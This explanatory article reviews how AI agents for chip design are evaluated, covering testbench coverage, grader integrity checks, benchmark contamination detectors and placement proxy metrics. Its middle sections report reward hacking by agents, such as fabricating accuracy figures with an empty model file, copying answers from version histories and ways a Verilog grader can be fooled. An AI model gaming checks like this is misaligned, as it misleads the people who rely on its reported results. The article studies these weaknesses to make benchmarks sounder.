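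Low coverage is informative because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. Several designs in the stimulus category began at between 20% and 40% coverage and rose towards full coverage, so the agent was clearly writing inputs that ran more of the code. High coverage is much less informative. For example, the adder whose limit is one too high passes two tests, 1 + 2 and 200 + 100, that together run both branches of its code. They miss the fault because it appears only when the sum is 256. Coverage would also be just as high if the testbench never checked the output.

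The 100% assertion figure is also an average over only 60 of the 67 designs, because the other seven had no usable coverage report at the end. Yu and colleagues describe the measurement as coverage of the design, so it is unclear how often each assertion's condition occurred or whether any assertion would fail on a faulty circuit.

More data would be most useful for checkers, which had the lowest first-round pass rate of the three categories, though the agent still completed them all in 19 iterations. Yu and colleagues report neither coverage nor the number of faults these checkers catch. Good debugging may explain almost all of the rise in pass rate from 3.8%, but the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the agent also learned what the harness would accept.

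### Edits to the grader

AIChipBench's integrity check targets the crudest kind of tailoring, in which the agent changes the grader's own files. For each protected file, the evaluator computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file is edited. It rejects the submission if any hash no longer matches.

Wang and colleagues tried out their gates on twelve designs with planted defects, some of which imitate cheating.

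| Planted defect | Public tests | Held-out tests | Synthesis | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the public tests written into the design | pass | reject | pass | reject |
| Lookup table that works only in simulation | pass | pass | reject | pass |
| Edited evaluator file | pass | pass | pass | reject |

The bottom two rows show that held-out tests alone are not enough. New inputs exposed the memorised answers, but not the edited evaluator or the table that no tool could turn into gates.

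AIChipBench's appendices report integrity-check counts for 458 submissions from real agents, and none of them triggered the check. The four agents together produced 360 of these while building or adapting three of the larger decoders, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 produced the other 98 in an earlier series of tasks. The paper gives no separate count for the remaining experiments, but its breakdown of all 1,152 attempts in the feedback study attributes every rejection to a circuit fault, a synthesis failure or a failed safety check, and none to an edited file.

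Zero cases in 458 submissions is a fairly strong result. If the submissions were independent, a true rate of 0.65% would have produced at least one case about 95% of the time. But the result applies only to these agents in this setting. The protocol makes protected files read-only and grades a clean copy of the design elsewhere, so an agent had little opportunity to edit them and nothing to gain. The count also excludes attempts that ran out of time or budget before submitting, which made up a quarter of attempts on the larger decoders. Matching hashes on the protected files don't rule out special cases in the circuit itself, because the agent is supposed to edit the circuit files.

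Other figures suggest that special-casing was at least not routine. In the experiment that varied the number of decoding steps, the evaluator rejected 63 of Sol 5.6's 121 submissions on the 16-step tasks. The agent had submitted 50 of those 63 after seeing that its design still failed public tests. The same was true of 24 of Fable 5.1's 35 rejected submissions. An agent trying to get a perfect public score would have patched the failing cases first. However, the public suite for these tasks had 1,344 cases and checked stored data as well as outputs, so patching may have been too much work. Patching would be easier on a benchmark with a few dozen short tests.

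### How often agents take shortcuts elsewhere

Studies in other fields have measured how often agents exploit weaknesses in their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on computing tasks such as searching logs, building a data pipeline and speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, but the setup left ordinary weaknesses in place, including grading scripts the agent could read and precomputed results stored next to the input. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A program then checked each run's log for exploits.

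Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one flagged run, the task was to train a model and report its accuracy. The agent saw that the checker only confirmed the report contained the right kinds of numbers, so it made up plausible ones and submitted an empty model file. This is much like satisfying a hardware checker that never fails. Among models that display their reasoning, 72% of the flagged runs included an explicit justification, and in most of the quoted examples the model describes the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

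These rates don't measure score inflation directly, because a run could be both flagged and correct. Thaman graded correctness separately, by recomputing the answers where the agent had no access. An agent that copies a precomputed answer gets the right result without showing that it could have worked it out.

Two of the patterns suggest a higher risk of exploits in chip design. Exploit rates were highest overall on tasks that asked agents to speed up programs. OpenAI's o3, for instance, took shortcuts in 14.5% of those tasks, compared with 7.5% of the data-pipeline tasks. Tuning a circuit for speed or area is similar work because it also rewards the agent for improving a measured number. Rates also rose for all 13 models when the honest solution took more effort. As the typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8%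 to 19.6%. Attempts on AIChipBench's larger decoders averaged more than 300 tool calls. It would be rash to extrapolate that far, but rates measured on short tasks probably underestimate the rates on long ones.

Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, by hiding unnecessary files, protecting the grading code, checking individual steps and making the output format stricter. Task success barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% is higher than the simple average of the 13 models' rates, which is 4.6%, so this experiment presumably covered a different mix of tasks. AIChipBench already has several of these protections, which may be part of the reason its integrity check caught nothing.

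### From software benchmarks to chip benchmarks

A benchmark's weaknesses can be measured before an agent exploits them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AIChipBench's, presents an automated auditor called BenchJack. It studies how a benchmark grades answers, looks for flaws and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

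That measures opportunity, since an agent may never notice a flaw, or may notice it and still do the task as intended. But at least one model did exploit such a flaw. Wang and colleagues describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers, worth about 20 points, from the projects' own version histories.

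The most damaging flaws arose where the agent and the grader shared an environment, or where the grader relied on output that the agent could change. Patching often failed to fix them. One round of patches mostly stopped the original attacks, but a new BenchJack run found that the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, and three rounds of patching brought their share below 10%. Some of the others would need a redesign because they ran the agent's code and the grader so closely together.

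None of the ten is a chip-design benchmark, and all 13 of Thaman's models are older than the four in AIChipBench, so neither study provides a rate for current hardware agents. But the structural weaknesses also apply to chip-design benchmarks. A typical Verilog grader compiles the agent's code together with the testbench, runs both in one simulation and reads the result from a log. Verilog code can print messages and end a simulation, so a careless grader may trust text that the submission can influence. HORIZON keeps its evaluator in the repository that the agent edits. A separate review step inspects each change before the agent can submit it, which offers some protection but depends on the reviewer noticing any tampering.

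Hardware also has defences that most software lacks. Synthesis rejects or ignores much of the code that works only in simulation, and an equivalence check bypasses the testbench. These defences work best when the submission is a circuit, and help less when the agent is writing a checker. In that case, the grader needs faulty designs to test the checker on.

Nobody can yet measure how much, if at all, tailoring answers to the grader contributed to HORIZON's perfect scores. Yu and colleagues note that existing RTL benchmarks generally have no way to detect such tailoring. An auditor with access to the repositories that hold HORIZON's saved designs and failure logs could count instances of it by looking for special cases, empty assertions and edits to the evaluator. The auditor could also run the checkers, 100% of which passed, against circuits with known faults.

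## Benchmark answers in the training data

A model can also pass a test because its training data contains the benchmark's problems or answers, which is called contamination. This can happen without misconduct, since a developer who collects public code in bulk may include a benchmark without noticing.

Benchmark answers can reach a model by several routes. The exact problem and its solution may be in the pre-training text, the large general collection a model first learns from. A near copy may be in a fine-tuning set, the smaller collection developers use to specialise a model in Verilog. Developers also train models on synthetic practice problems written by another model, and these may be variants of benchmark problems which that other model has seen. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. This inflates the score in the same way, though it isn't strictly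 contamination because the answer was never in the training data. IQuest-Coder-V1 did something similar when it copied bug fixes from version histories.

### Why Verilog benchmarks are exposed

Little public Verilog is available for training. *ScaleRTL* (2025) cites this scarcity as a main reason general-purpose models do poorly on hardware benchmarks. Developers of Verilog models therefore have an incentive to train on nearly everything they can find, and benchmark authors take designs from the same public sources. *NotSoTiny* points out that many benchmark designs come from well-known textbooks, open repositories and educational sites. HDLBits, the source of VerilogEval's problems, is one such site.

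In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) searched two public fine-tuning sets for the closest designs to the reference solutions of VerilogEval and RTLLM, using a plagiarism detector that compares program structure. Both sets contained close matches. The matches were closer in RTLCoder, whose examples came from a GPT model, than in VeriGen, which consists of code from GitHub and textbooks. However, a structural match doesn't prove copying, because two independently written counters will have a similar structure.

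Newer benchmarks can also have answers that appear in training data. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, includes tasks built from 10,028 modules, about 90% of which come from four datasets that other researchers had released for Verilog generation.

### Two detectors

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. *VeriContaminated* uses two methods for this.

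Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model would not have predicted. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is the mean log-probability of the k% least likely tokens:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

The sum runs over the E selected tokens of the text x, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A higher score suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

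With k set to 20, as Shi and colleagues recommend, only the two least likely tokens count in a ten-token line of Verilog. Suppose a model gives eight of the tokens high probabilities but gives the other two only 0.5 and 0.2, perhaps because the line's author chose an unusual signal name. The score is (ln 0.5 + ln 0.2) / 2, or −1.15. If the model had seen the line in training and gave those two tokens 0.9 and 0.8, the score would be −0.16. *VeriContaminated* uses thresholds between 0 and 1, so it presumably converts the scores back into probabilities. The two scores then become 0.32 and 0.85, and the paper's threshold of 0.55 would flag only the second.

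The other detector, Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), needs only a model's answers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues define it in *Generalization or Memorization* (2024), which *VeriContaminated* cites. *VeriContaminated* uses the name CDD in its methods section but CCD in its abstract. Three of its authors, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, later called the metric "Cross-Document Distance" in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), although it compares a model's answers to one prompt with each other, not with any document.

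CDD first records the model's most likely answer, s_0, and then samples n more answers with some randomness. It computes

Peak = (number of samples with ED(s_i, s_0) ≤ α × l) / n

where ED is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens. By default α is 0.05, which allows up to five edits, and CDD flags the problem if Peak exceeds 0.01. With the usual 50 samples, a single close match is enough.

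### What VeriContaminated found

Wang and colleagues ran both detectors on twelve models, with 50 samples per problem, and also measured how many problems each model solved. The table gives their results at the default settings, as rounded percentages of each benchmark's problems.

| Model | CDD flags, RTLLM | CDD flags, VerilogEval | Min-K% flags, RTLLM | Min-K% flags, VerilogEval | Passed, RTLLM | Passed, VerilogEval |
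|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 44 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 32 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 58 | 27 | 8 | 10 | 42 | 20 |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78 | 26 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 18 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22 | 33 | 84 | 53 | 20 | 10 |
| phi-4 mini | 54 | 22 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| LLaMA 2 | 24 | 18 | 84 | 68 | 0 | 4 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 11 | 24 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
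| Minitron 4B | 38 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA 1 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model size also made a large difference. When CDD counted only exact matches, it flagged about 20% of problems for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 and nearly all of them for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions.

The table gives several reasons to doubt Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination explains the strong results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both detectors flagged GPT-3.5 on every RTLLM problem, yet it failed 68% of them, so whatever it remembered was usually not a working answer. DeepSeek-Coder solved almost as much of RTLLM as GPT-4o, although its Min-K% rate was 8% and GPT-4o's was 98%. LLaMA 2 solved none of the RTLLM problems despite a rate of 84%. The two detectors also disagree widely on some models, such as CodeQwen (78% and 10%).

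The Min-K% rates may largely reflect the models' confidence in their own answers. Wang and colleagues discuss the probabilities of tokens that the models generate, which suggests that they scored the models' answers rather than the reference solutions. A model can give its own answer a high probability even if the answer is wrong and the problem is new to it.

### Familiar code and false alarms

CDD can also flag a model that is confident but has never seen the problem. Suppose such a model gives its preferred token a probability of 95% at every step of a 100-token answer. A random sample then has a 0.6% chance of matching the preferred answer exactly, and the chance that at least one of 50 samples matches is about 26%. At 98% per token, that chance rises to 99.9%. A modest gain in confidence can therefore take a model from few flags to nearly 100% without any contamination. False flags are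 more likely in Verilog because an answer often begins with the list of inputs and outputs, which the prompt specifies.

Dong and colleagues used much stricter settings than the default when they tested ChatGPT on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems. They counted only exact matches and flagged a problem only if more than 20% of samples matched. They still flagged 24% of the problems for one version of ChatGPT and 41% for a later one, but none of 90 programming problems published after the training data ended. These results are better evidence of contamination than the Verilog rates, which come from the looser default settings.

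Min-K% has a similar weakness. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it tends to flag unseen text as training data when the text is made up of common words. A short counter or shift register is the Verilog equivalent of such text because it uses the same few keywords and signal names as thousands of others.

The detectors are also less reliable than their published accuracy suggests. Shi and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.72. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a seen text above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. Their seen texts were old Wikipedia articles and their unseen texts were new ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) repeated the test with seen and unseen articles drawn from the same collection, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. The detector had apparently been separating old topics from new ones. On code that Dong and colleagues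 deliberately leaked to models, CDD classified 71.5% of cases correctly and Min-K% classified 56.3% correctly.

These detectors can also miss real contamination. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained small models on known benchmark problems and found that CDD performed close to chance in most conditions, because the models had learned from the problems without memorising them word for word. Min-K% did better. A low CDD rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, at least for small models.

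An example from *VeriContaminated* shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has memorised a hardware design. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on public Verilog and asked it for RTLLM's 8-bit adder. The original model had handled the carry incorrectly, but the fine-tuned one chained eight one-bit adders together, as the reference does, and got it right. Wang and colleagues treat this as a memorised answer, but the prompt asks for a series of one-bit adders, and the model wrote the logic inside each one differently from the reference. The model may have learned from fine-tuning how to build an adder, rather than memorised the answer.

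Faulty benchmark problems can also help show whether a model has memorised the answers. In *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues found that 14 problems in the first version of VerilogEval had misleading or incomplete descriptions. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o, consistently failed these problems. A model that remembered the reference solutions could have passed them anyway. GPT-4o had therefore probably not memorised these 14, even though CDD flagged it on all of VerilogEval.

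### From a flag to points of score

Correctly flagging a model as contaminated doesn't show how much its score is inflated. Dong and colleagues trained a model on leaked problems a set number of times. Its pass@1 was 21.9% with no leak, 25.7% after one exposure, 55.3% after seven and 93.0% after 20. All the versions trained on leaked problems count as contaminated, but the inflation ranges from about 4 to 71 percentage points.

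To measure how much memorization inflates an existing model's score, researchers need a test that is as hard as the original benchmark but in which memorized answers don't help. One approach is to reword each specification without changing the circuit it describes. A model that relies on the familiar wording should then score lower.

*RTL-BenchMT* did this for Verilog. One agent wrote four new versions of each description, in styles such as a tutorial or a formal specification, and another checked that the meaning was unchanged. The score of CodeV, a model fine-tuned on Verilog, fell by 9.6%. Scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek fell slightly, while LLaMA's rose by up to 6.1%. LLaMA's gain can't come from memory, so the new wording must have made some problems easier or clearer, which makes small changes in either direction hard to interpret. When the team corrected only the faulty descriptions,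 GPT-4o's score on the first version of VerilogEval rose by 3.8 points.

*RTL-BenchLS* repeated the experiment with newer models, including CodeV-R1 and QiMeng-SALV, which specialise in Verilog. The table gives the percentage-point change in pass rate after rewriting.

| Model | RTLLM | VerilogEval | RTL-BenchLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.0 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| CodeV-R1 | +6.0 | −0.6 | +5.5 |
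| QiMeng-SALV | −2.0 | −0.6 | +3.7 |

No score falls by more than two points. The researchers also count the problems that a model passes in the original wording but fails in the new one, and treat these as signs of overfitting. QiMeng-SALV had ten such problems on VerilogEval, but it also had nine that it failed in the original wording and passed in the new one. Ordinary variation between runs would produce about as many switches in each direction, so the ten are not evidence of memorisation. However, with 19 switches among 156 problems, the margin of error is around five points either way, so the test could miss a modest amount of inflation.

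Rewording a problem tests only for memorisation that depends on the wording. A model may recognise a traffic-light controller from any description, and the grader usually requires the original module and port names, which can also prompt recall. A stricter test would rename the whole interface in both the specification and the testbench. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tried something similar with software and found that hiding the names in a program consistently lowered models' accuracy, even when the task was only to work out what the program does. Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of that loss, because a good name tells the reader what a signal or variable is for.

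The same paper also changed the inputs to familiar programs, and some models occasionally gave the old outputs. A similar test for hardware could slightly change the required behaviour. For example, a decimal counter, which normally restarts after 9, could restart after 11. This is no harder to design, but a model reciting the standard version would get it wrong.

### Problems newer than the model

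A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training ended, so *NotSoTiny* takes its problems from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that has hobbyists' and students' designs manufactured in batches two to five times a year. Each task removes one module from a real design, and the model must recreate it from the surrounding code.

The paper also reports Min-K% scores for 11 models from the second half of 2024, this time on the reference solutions. RTLLM scored consistently higher than every Tiny Tapeout batch, which the paper interprets as a sign of contamination. That may be right, but RTLLM consists largely of standard circuits, and Tiny Tapeout's hobbyist designs are more unusual, so the same gap could appear even if the models had seen neither.

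The pass rates for each batch are more informative, and they show no clear benefit from memorization. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved 11.7% of the tasks in the oldest batch and 12.7% of those in the newest, from 2025. The four largest models in the study each did worst on the oldest batch, which they were most likely to have seen. Batches vary in difficulty, though, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect.

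*RTL-BenchLS* allows a rougher comparison between general and specialised models. GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 82.1% on VerilogEval and 54.1% on the new benchmark's equivalent tasks, a fall of 28 points. The specialised CodeV-R1 fell by 23 points, from 68.8% to 45.4%. If CodeV-R1 had relied much more on memorised answers for its VerilogEval score, it should have fallen further than GPT-5.4. But the new benchmark draws on public Verilog datasets, so CodeV-R1 may have had an advantage there too.

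### Remedies and their costs

Keeping problems private is the simplest protection, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes, which are common even in public benchmarks. *RTL-BenchMT* found that between 4% and 10% of the problems in the Verilog sets it examined were faulty. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the problems to the company that runs it, so they become less private with use.

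Regularly replacing the problems avoids this but takes continual work. NotSoTiny's automatic pipeline produced 5,309 tasks from its first batches. Removing near duplicates left 3,062, of which 1,114 worked with the automatic equivalence check. The original testbenches were too lenient to replace this check, as they accepted 95–97% of the generated code that compiled. Under the equivalence check, the best model solved 23% of the tasks. Replacing problems also makes scores from different years harder to compare, unless someone reruns the older models on the new problems.

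Developers can filter benchmark problems out of the training data, but a search for exact matches misses reworded copies and synthetic variants. Removing everything with a similar structure would also remove many ordinary adders and counters, and public Verilog is already scarce. As an alternative, Knechtel and colleagues describe "machine unlearning", in which developers adjust a trained model to reduce the influence of particular examples. They report that it can remove benchmark data while preserving the model's ability to write Verilog.

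*VeriContaminated* tried a different kind of filter, TED, which Dong and colleagues developed along with CDD. TED leaves the model unchanged and filters its answers, although the survey by Knechtel and colleagues describes it as filtering the training set. TED discards duplicate samples and those that closely resemble the model's most likely answer, then computes the pass rate from the rest. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, TED reduced the score of the model with 20 exposures from 93.0% to 30.8%, much closer to its clean score of 21.9%.

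Wang and colleagues applied TED to two copies of LLaMA 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on RTLCoder's data and the other on VeriGen's. The models solved fewer problems as more samples were discarded, and the share of code with valid syntax fell about twice as fast as the share that worked. They attribute the lower pass rates to the removal of memorised answers. But a simple circuit may have only one natural solution. If a model is asked to reverse eight bits, its most likely answer is probably correct, and TED will discard that answer even if the model worked it out for itself.

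None of these filters stops an agent from searching for the answer during the test. Cutting off network access does, unless the solutions are stored in the test environment, such as in a project's version history. It also makes the test less realistic, because engineers look up manuals and error messages all the time. A benchmark can reduce this problem by supplying an offline copy of the documentation that the task requires.

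## Proxy measures and the finished chip

A testbench at least runs the design it grades, whereas macro placement benchmarks usually score a layout before it has wires, using a proxy for the finished chip's quality. Even if the score is accurate and the problem is new to the agent, the finished chip may be no better than before.

Benchmarks use proxies because the real measurement is slow. Partcl, a company that builds chip-design software for graphics processors, says placement and timing analysis take hours to days, and a program that searches for good layouts has to compare thousands of them. For example, *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents VeoPlace, a system that tries 2,000 layouts per run. The paper's timings imply that placing and scoring each layout takes roughly one to three minutes. If each layout also needed three hours of routing and timing analysis,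 the run would take another 250 days.

### Estimating wire before there is any

The most common proxy is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). A net is a set of pins that have to be wired together. To estimate how much wire a net needs, draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its pins, then add the rectangle's width to its height. The total, as Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Order Matters*, is

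HPWL = Σ [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)]

where the sum runs over all nets, and x and y are the positions of whatever each net connects.

A net with pins at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 3) fits in a rectangle 5 wide and 4 high, so its HPWL is 9. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and 9 units of wire are just enough to connect these pins. A horizontal wire at height 3 runs 5 units left from the third pin, a 1-unit branch goes down to the first pin, and a 3-unit branch goes up to the second.

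Suppose a memory block fills the space from x = 2 to x = 6 between heights 4 and 5, and no wire can cross it. The wire to the top pin has to go around the block, which raises the total to 11 units, but the HPWL is still 9. Nets with more pins can need extra wire even without an obstacle. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 1 unit have an HPWL of 2 but need 3 units of wire.

HPWL also weights all nets equally, so a unit of wire on the path that limits the chip's clock speed counts the same as a unit on a path with plenty of time to spare.

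Some programs take a further shortcut and compute HPWL for the macros alone, which is possible as soon as the macros are placed. According to *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), HPWL that includes the standard cells is more closely related to the finished chip's performance. But it takes much longer to compute, because a design may have a few hundred macros and millions of cells.

### Adding density and congestion

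Minimising wirelength alone pulls everything together, and crowded blocks are hard to wire. Some benchmarks therefore use a combined cost, where lower is better:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

A cost of this kind also guided AlphaChip, Google's placement system. Naveen Venkat summarises the terms in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. The scorer measures wirelength as HPWL, rescaled so that large and small designs are comparable. For density, it divides the chip into a grid and uses the fullest 10% of the squares. For congestion, it estimates wiring demand in each part of the grid and uses the worst 5%.

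The wirelength term leaves out detours and timing, as in the three-pin example. The density term measures how full an area is but not the shape of its free space. Two areas can be equally full when one has a single wide gap and the other has several narrow slivers, but cells and wires fit much better in the wide gap. The congestion term is only a forecast, made before any router has tried to connect the pins or obey the factory's spacing rules. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flipping a macro, which may hardly change its wirelength or density but can decide whether its pins face open space or the back of another block. None of the three terms includes slack or power.

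### ChiPBench's comparison with finished layouts

*Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well proxy measures predict the quality of the finished chip. Its benchmark, ChiPBench, is unrelated to the Verilog suite ChipBench. The researchers took macro positions from six placement programs and used OpenROAD to complete each layout in the same way.

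The table gives average results relative to OpenROAD's own macro placer, so 1.100 means 10% worse. Total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of the slack on all paths that are too slow for the clock. If three paths are late by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 nanoseconds, the worst slack is −0.5 nanoseconds and TNS is −0.8 nanoseconds.

| Placer | Macro HPWL | Full HPWL | Routed wire | Worst slack | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
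| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.027 | 1.099 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.044 | 1.097 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 0.974 | 1.059 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.892 | 0.950 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.119 | 1.148 | 1.014 | 0.978 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 0.976 | 1.024 | 1.031 | 1.355 |

MaskPlace did worst of the six on all three measures of wire and best on both measures of timing. AutoDMP had the least routed wire and the worst timing. Across the six rows, the correlation between full HPWL and routed wire is 0.97, so HPWL predicted routed wire well. The correlation between full HPWL and TNS is −0.70, so programs with shorter wires tended to have worse timing. Six points are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that minimising wire improved timing. On individual designs, Wang and colleagues found a very strong correlation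 between full HPWL and routed wire, but only weak correlations between macro HPWL and any of the final measures, and between routed wire and timing.

One of their designs, a version of the Ariane processor called ariane133, suggests why. AutoDMP used 17% less wire than OpenROAD's placer and slightly less power, but its TNS was −1,914 nanoseconds, compared with −597 for OpenROAD's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the timing-repair step, which added fewer buffers (cells that strengthen a signal) to AutoDMP's layout. Adding fewer buffers saves area and power but doesn't speed up the slow paths.

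Twelve of the test's 20 circuits have no macros, so at most eight can be used to compare macro placers. Li and colleagues add that the layouts were only about 30% full, whereas 60–70% is common in practice. The test also used programs from 2024, and newer ones do better.

### Evidence from 2026

VeoPlace's results are more favourable to the proxy. A vision-language model uses pictures of earlier layouts and their scores to suggest where to put the macros. DREAMPlace then pulls the macros towards those positions while it minimises wirelength. The search uses only full HPWL. After the search, Uchendu and colleagues routed four designs. These are the averages for their version of ariane133.

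| Placer | Routed wire (metres) | Worst slack (ns) | TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace 4.3.0 | 5.93 | −0.368 | −645 |
| VeoPlace with DREAMPlace | 5.98 | −0.339 | −549 |
| Hier-RTLMP | 6.91 | −0.411 | −719 |
| EGPlace | 7.12 | −0.688 | −1,431 |
| LaMPlace | 7.49 | −0.496 | −1,259 |
| WireMask-EA | 7.51 | −0.820 | −2,002 |

In these results, less wire mostly goes with better timing, the reverse of the pattern in ChiPBench. VeoPlace reduced DREAMPlace's total negative slack (TNS) by 15% with about the same amount of wire. It also had the smallest area and the best or equal-best TNS on all four designs.

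The other designs add less than this suggests. On ariane136, another version of the processor, both VeoPlace and DREAMPlace met the clock target, and Hier-RTLMP had the most slack despite using 17% more wire than VeoPlace. On the largest design, all six programs missed the target by about 150 nanoseconds, and VeoPlace led DREAMPlace by 0.13 nanoseconds. A layout that misses by that much needs a different design or a slower clock, so the lead has no practical value.

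Mo and colleagues had a language model write rules for the order in which a simple program places macros, and called the system OrderPlace. They routed four designs and compared the results with those of an earlier program, EfficientPlace. OrderPlace had lower HPWL, the proxy measure, on all four, as well as less routed wire and slightly less area. Worst slack improved on three designs and worsened on the fourth, from −11.7 to −13.4 nanoseconds. TNS also improved on three of the four. Power rose by 1% to 5% on all four, although Mo and colleagues describe it as higher only "in some cases".

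OrderPlace also uses a proxy for fully optimised HPWL, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the finished chip. Fully optimising a layout for every candidate rule would take too long, so it ranks the rules by their average HPWL over 50 quick placements. On one test circuit, the rule with the best quick score finished third after full optimisation, with 9% more wire than the winner. OrderPlace still selected the winner because it fully optimises its top four rules, and the winner was among them.

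The strongest recent evidence against HPWL comes from PlaceReasoner-Beta, Li and colleagues' multi-agent system. Its agents propose layouts, inspect them as images, and revise them using feedback that includes routing results, but they never optimise wirelength directly. On eight designs with a square outline, DREAMPlace 4.0 finished routing only five, and its routed wire on those was 37–97% longer than PlaceReasoner's. On one processor module, it used 3.81 metres of wire, compared with PlaceReasoner's 2.29, and broke the factory's design rules in 63,393 places. DREAMPlace had put many of the macros in the interior, leaving narrow gaps that the router had trouble using, while PlaceReasoner put them along the edges and kept one large area free for cells. Li and colleagues conclude that positions chosen to minimise estimated wire can force detours, as in the three-pin example.

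However, the rival program's age or setup may explain part of this gap. DREAMPlace 4.0 timed out on ariane133 in Li and colleagues' test, but in the VeoPlace study, version 4.3.0 had the least wire of any program on a version of the same processor. The layouts also differed, and detours are more likely on a crowded chip. Li and colleagues report the best of five runs for each method.

They also compared the five candidate layouts that PlaceReasoner produced for each of 16 tasks. Among candidates for the same task, TNS typically varied by 80% of its average, power by 1.6% and area by 0.3%. The TNS figure is high partly because some designs have almost no late paths, so a small difference is a large percentage. Even so, the choice of macro positions mostly affects timing, which the combined proxy cost leaves out.

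### A contest with two stages

Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading ran a macro placement contest in 2026 that used both kinds of measurement. Each team of up to five people submitted one program by 21 May. The program could use any method, but had to finish each design within an hour on the judges' machine, with no network access.

The first stage ranked programs by their average proxy cost on 17 IBM circuits from a 2004 benchmark suite, each with 246 to 537 macros. The circuits were public, and teams could train on them. The top seven programs would then go through the full OpenROAD flow on four other public designs and one or two hidden ones. Judges would compare each program's worst slack, TNS and area with those of two standard baselines, RePlAce and simulated annealing. The program with the largest overall improvement would win a grand prize of $20,000, unless its timing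 on any design was worse than that of both baselines. If no program qualified, the first-stage leader would get $20,000 instead.

Several rules were meant to stop teams from gaming the proxy. Teams could not modify the scorer, store solutions for particular circuits or let macros overlap at all. To save time, the scorer treats clusters of standard cells as blocks, called "soft macros". A program that shrank these clusters would lower the density score without making any real cell smaller, so Partcl banned resizing and reset the clusters to their original sizes every time the scorer ran. Programs could still move them.

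Judges also reran the submissions, and some scores changed a lot. The team RUDY Can't Fail reported 1.3605, better than RePlAce's 1.4578, but the judges measured 1.5397. An early entry from the team Cezar went from 1.037 to 1.1893, and the team later said a bug had caused the mismatch. Another team's main placement tool was incompatible with the software on the judges' machine, so only its fallback method ran. The judges disqualified one entry with a reported score of 1.3255 because its layouts contained 1,939 overlaps.

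Other scores barely changed, and a few improved. The team vmallela, for example, had reported 1.1 and got 1.0109 when its entry was rerun. Software faults caused most of the gaps that were explained, which suggests that rerunning entries was mainly useful for catching mistakes. In mid-May, 33 teams ranked above RePlAce on the leaderboard, but the judges had not yet verified most of their scores.

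### Archgen's search on the scorer

Archgen was ninth at that point, with a score of 1.16511. According to Venkat, a team member, it finished first with a verified score of 0.9507, 35% below RePlAce's.

The team's first program scored between 1.4 and 1.5. It improved to just above 1.2 by trying small moves, computing the exact proxy cost after each one, and keeping only those that lowered the cost without making macros overlap. The official scorer was too slow to run after every move, so the team wrote a faster version that recalculated only the nets attached to the moved macro, the grid squares it had left or entered, and the affected congestion estimates.

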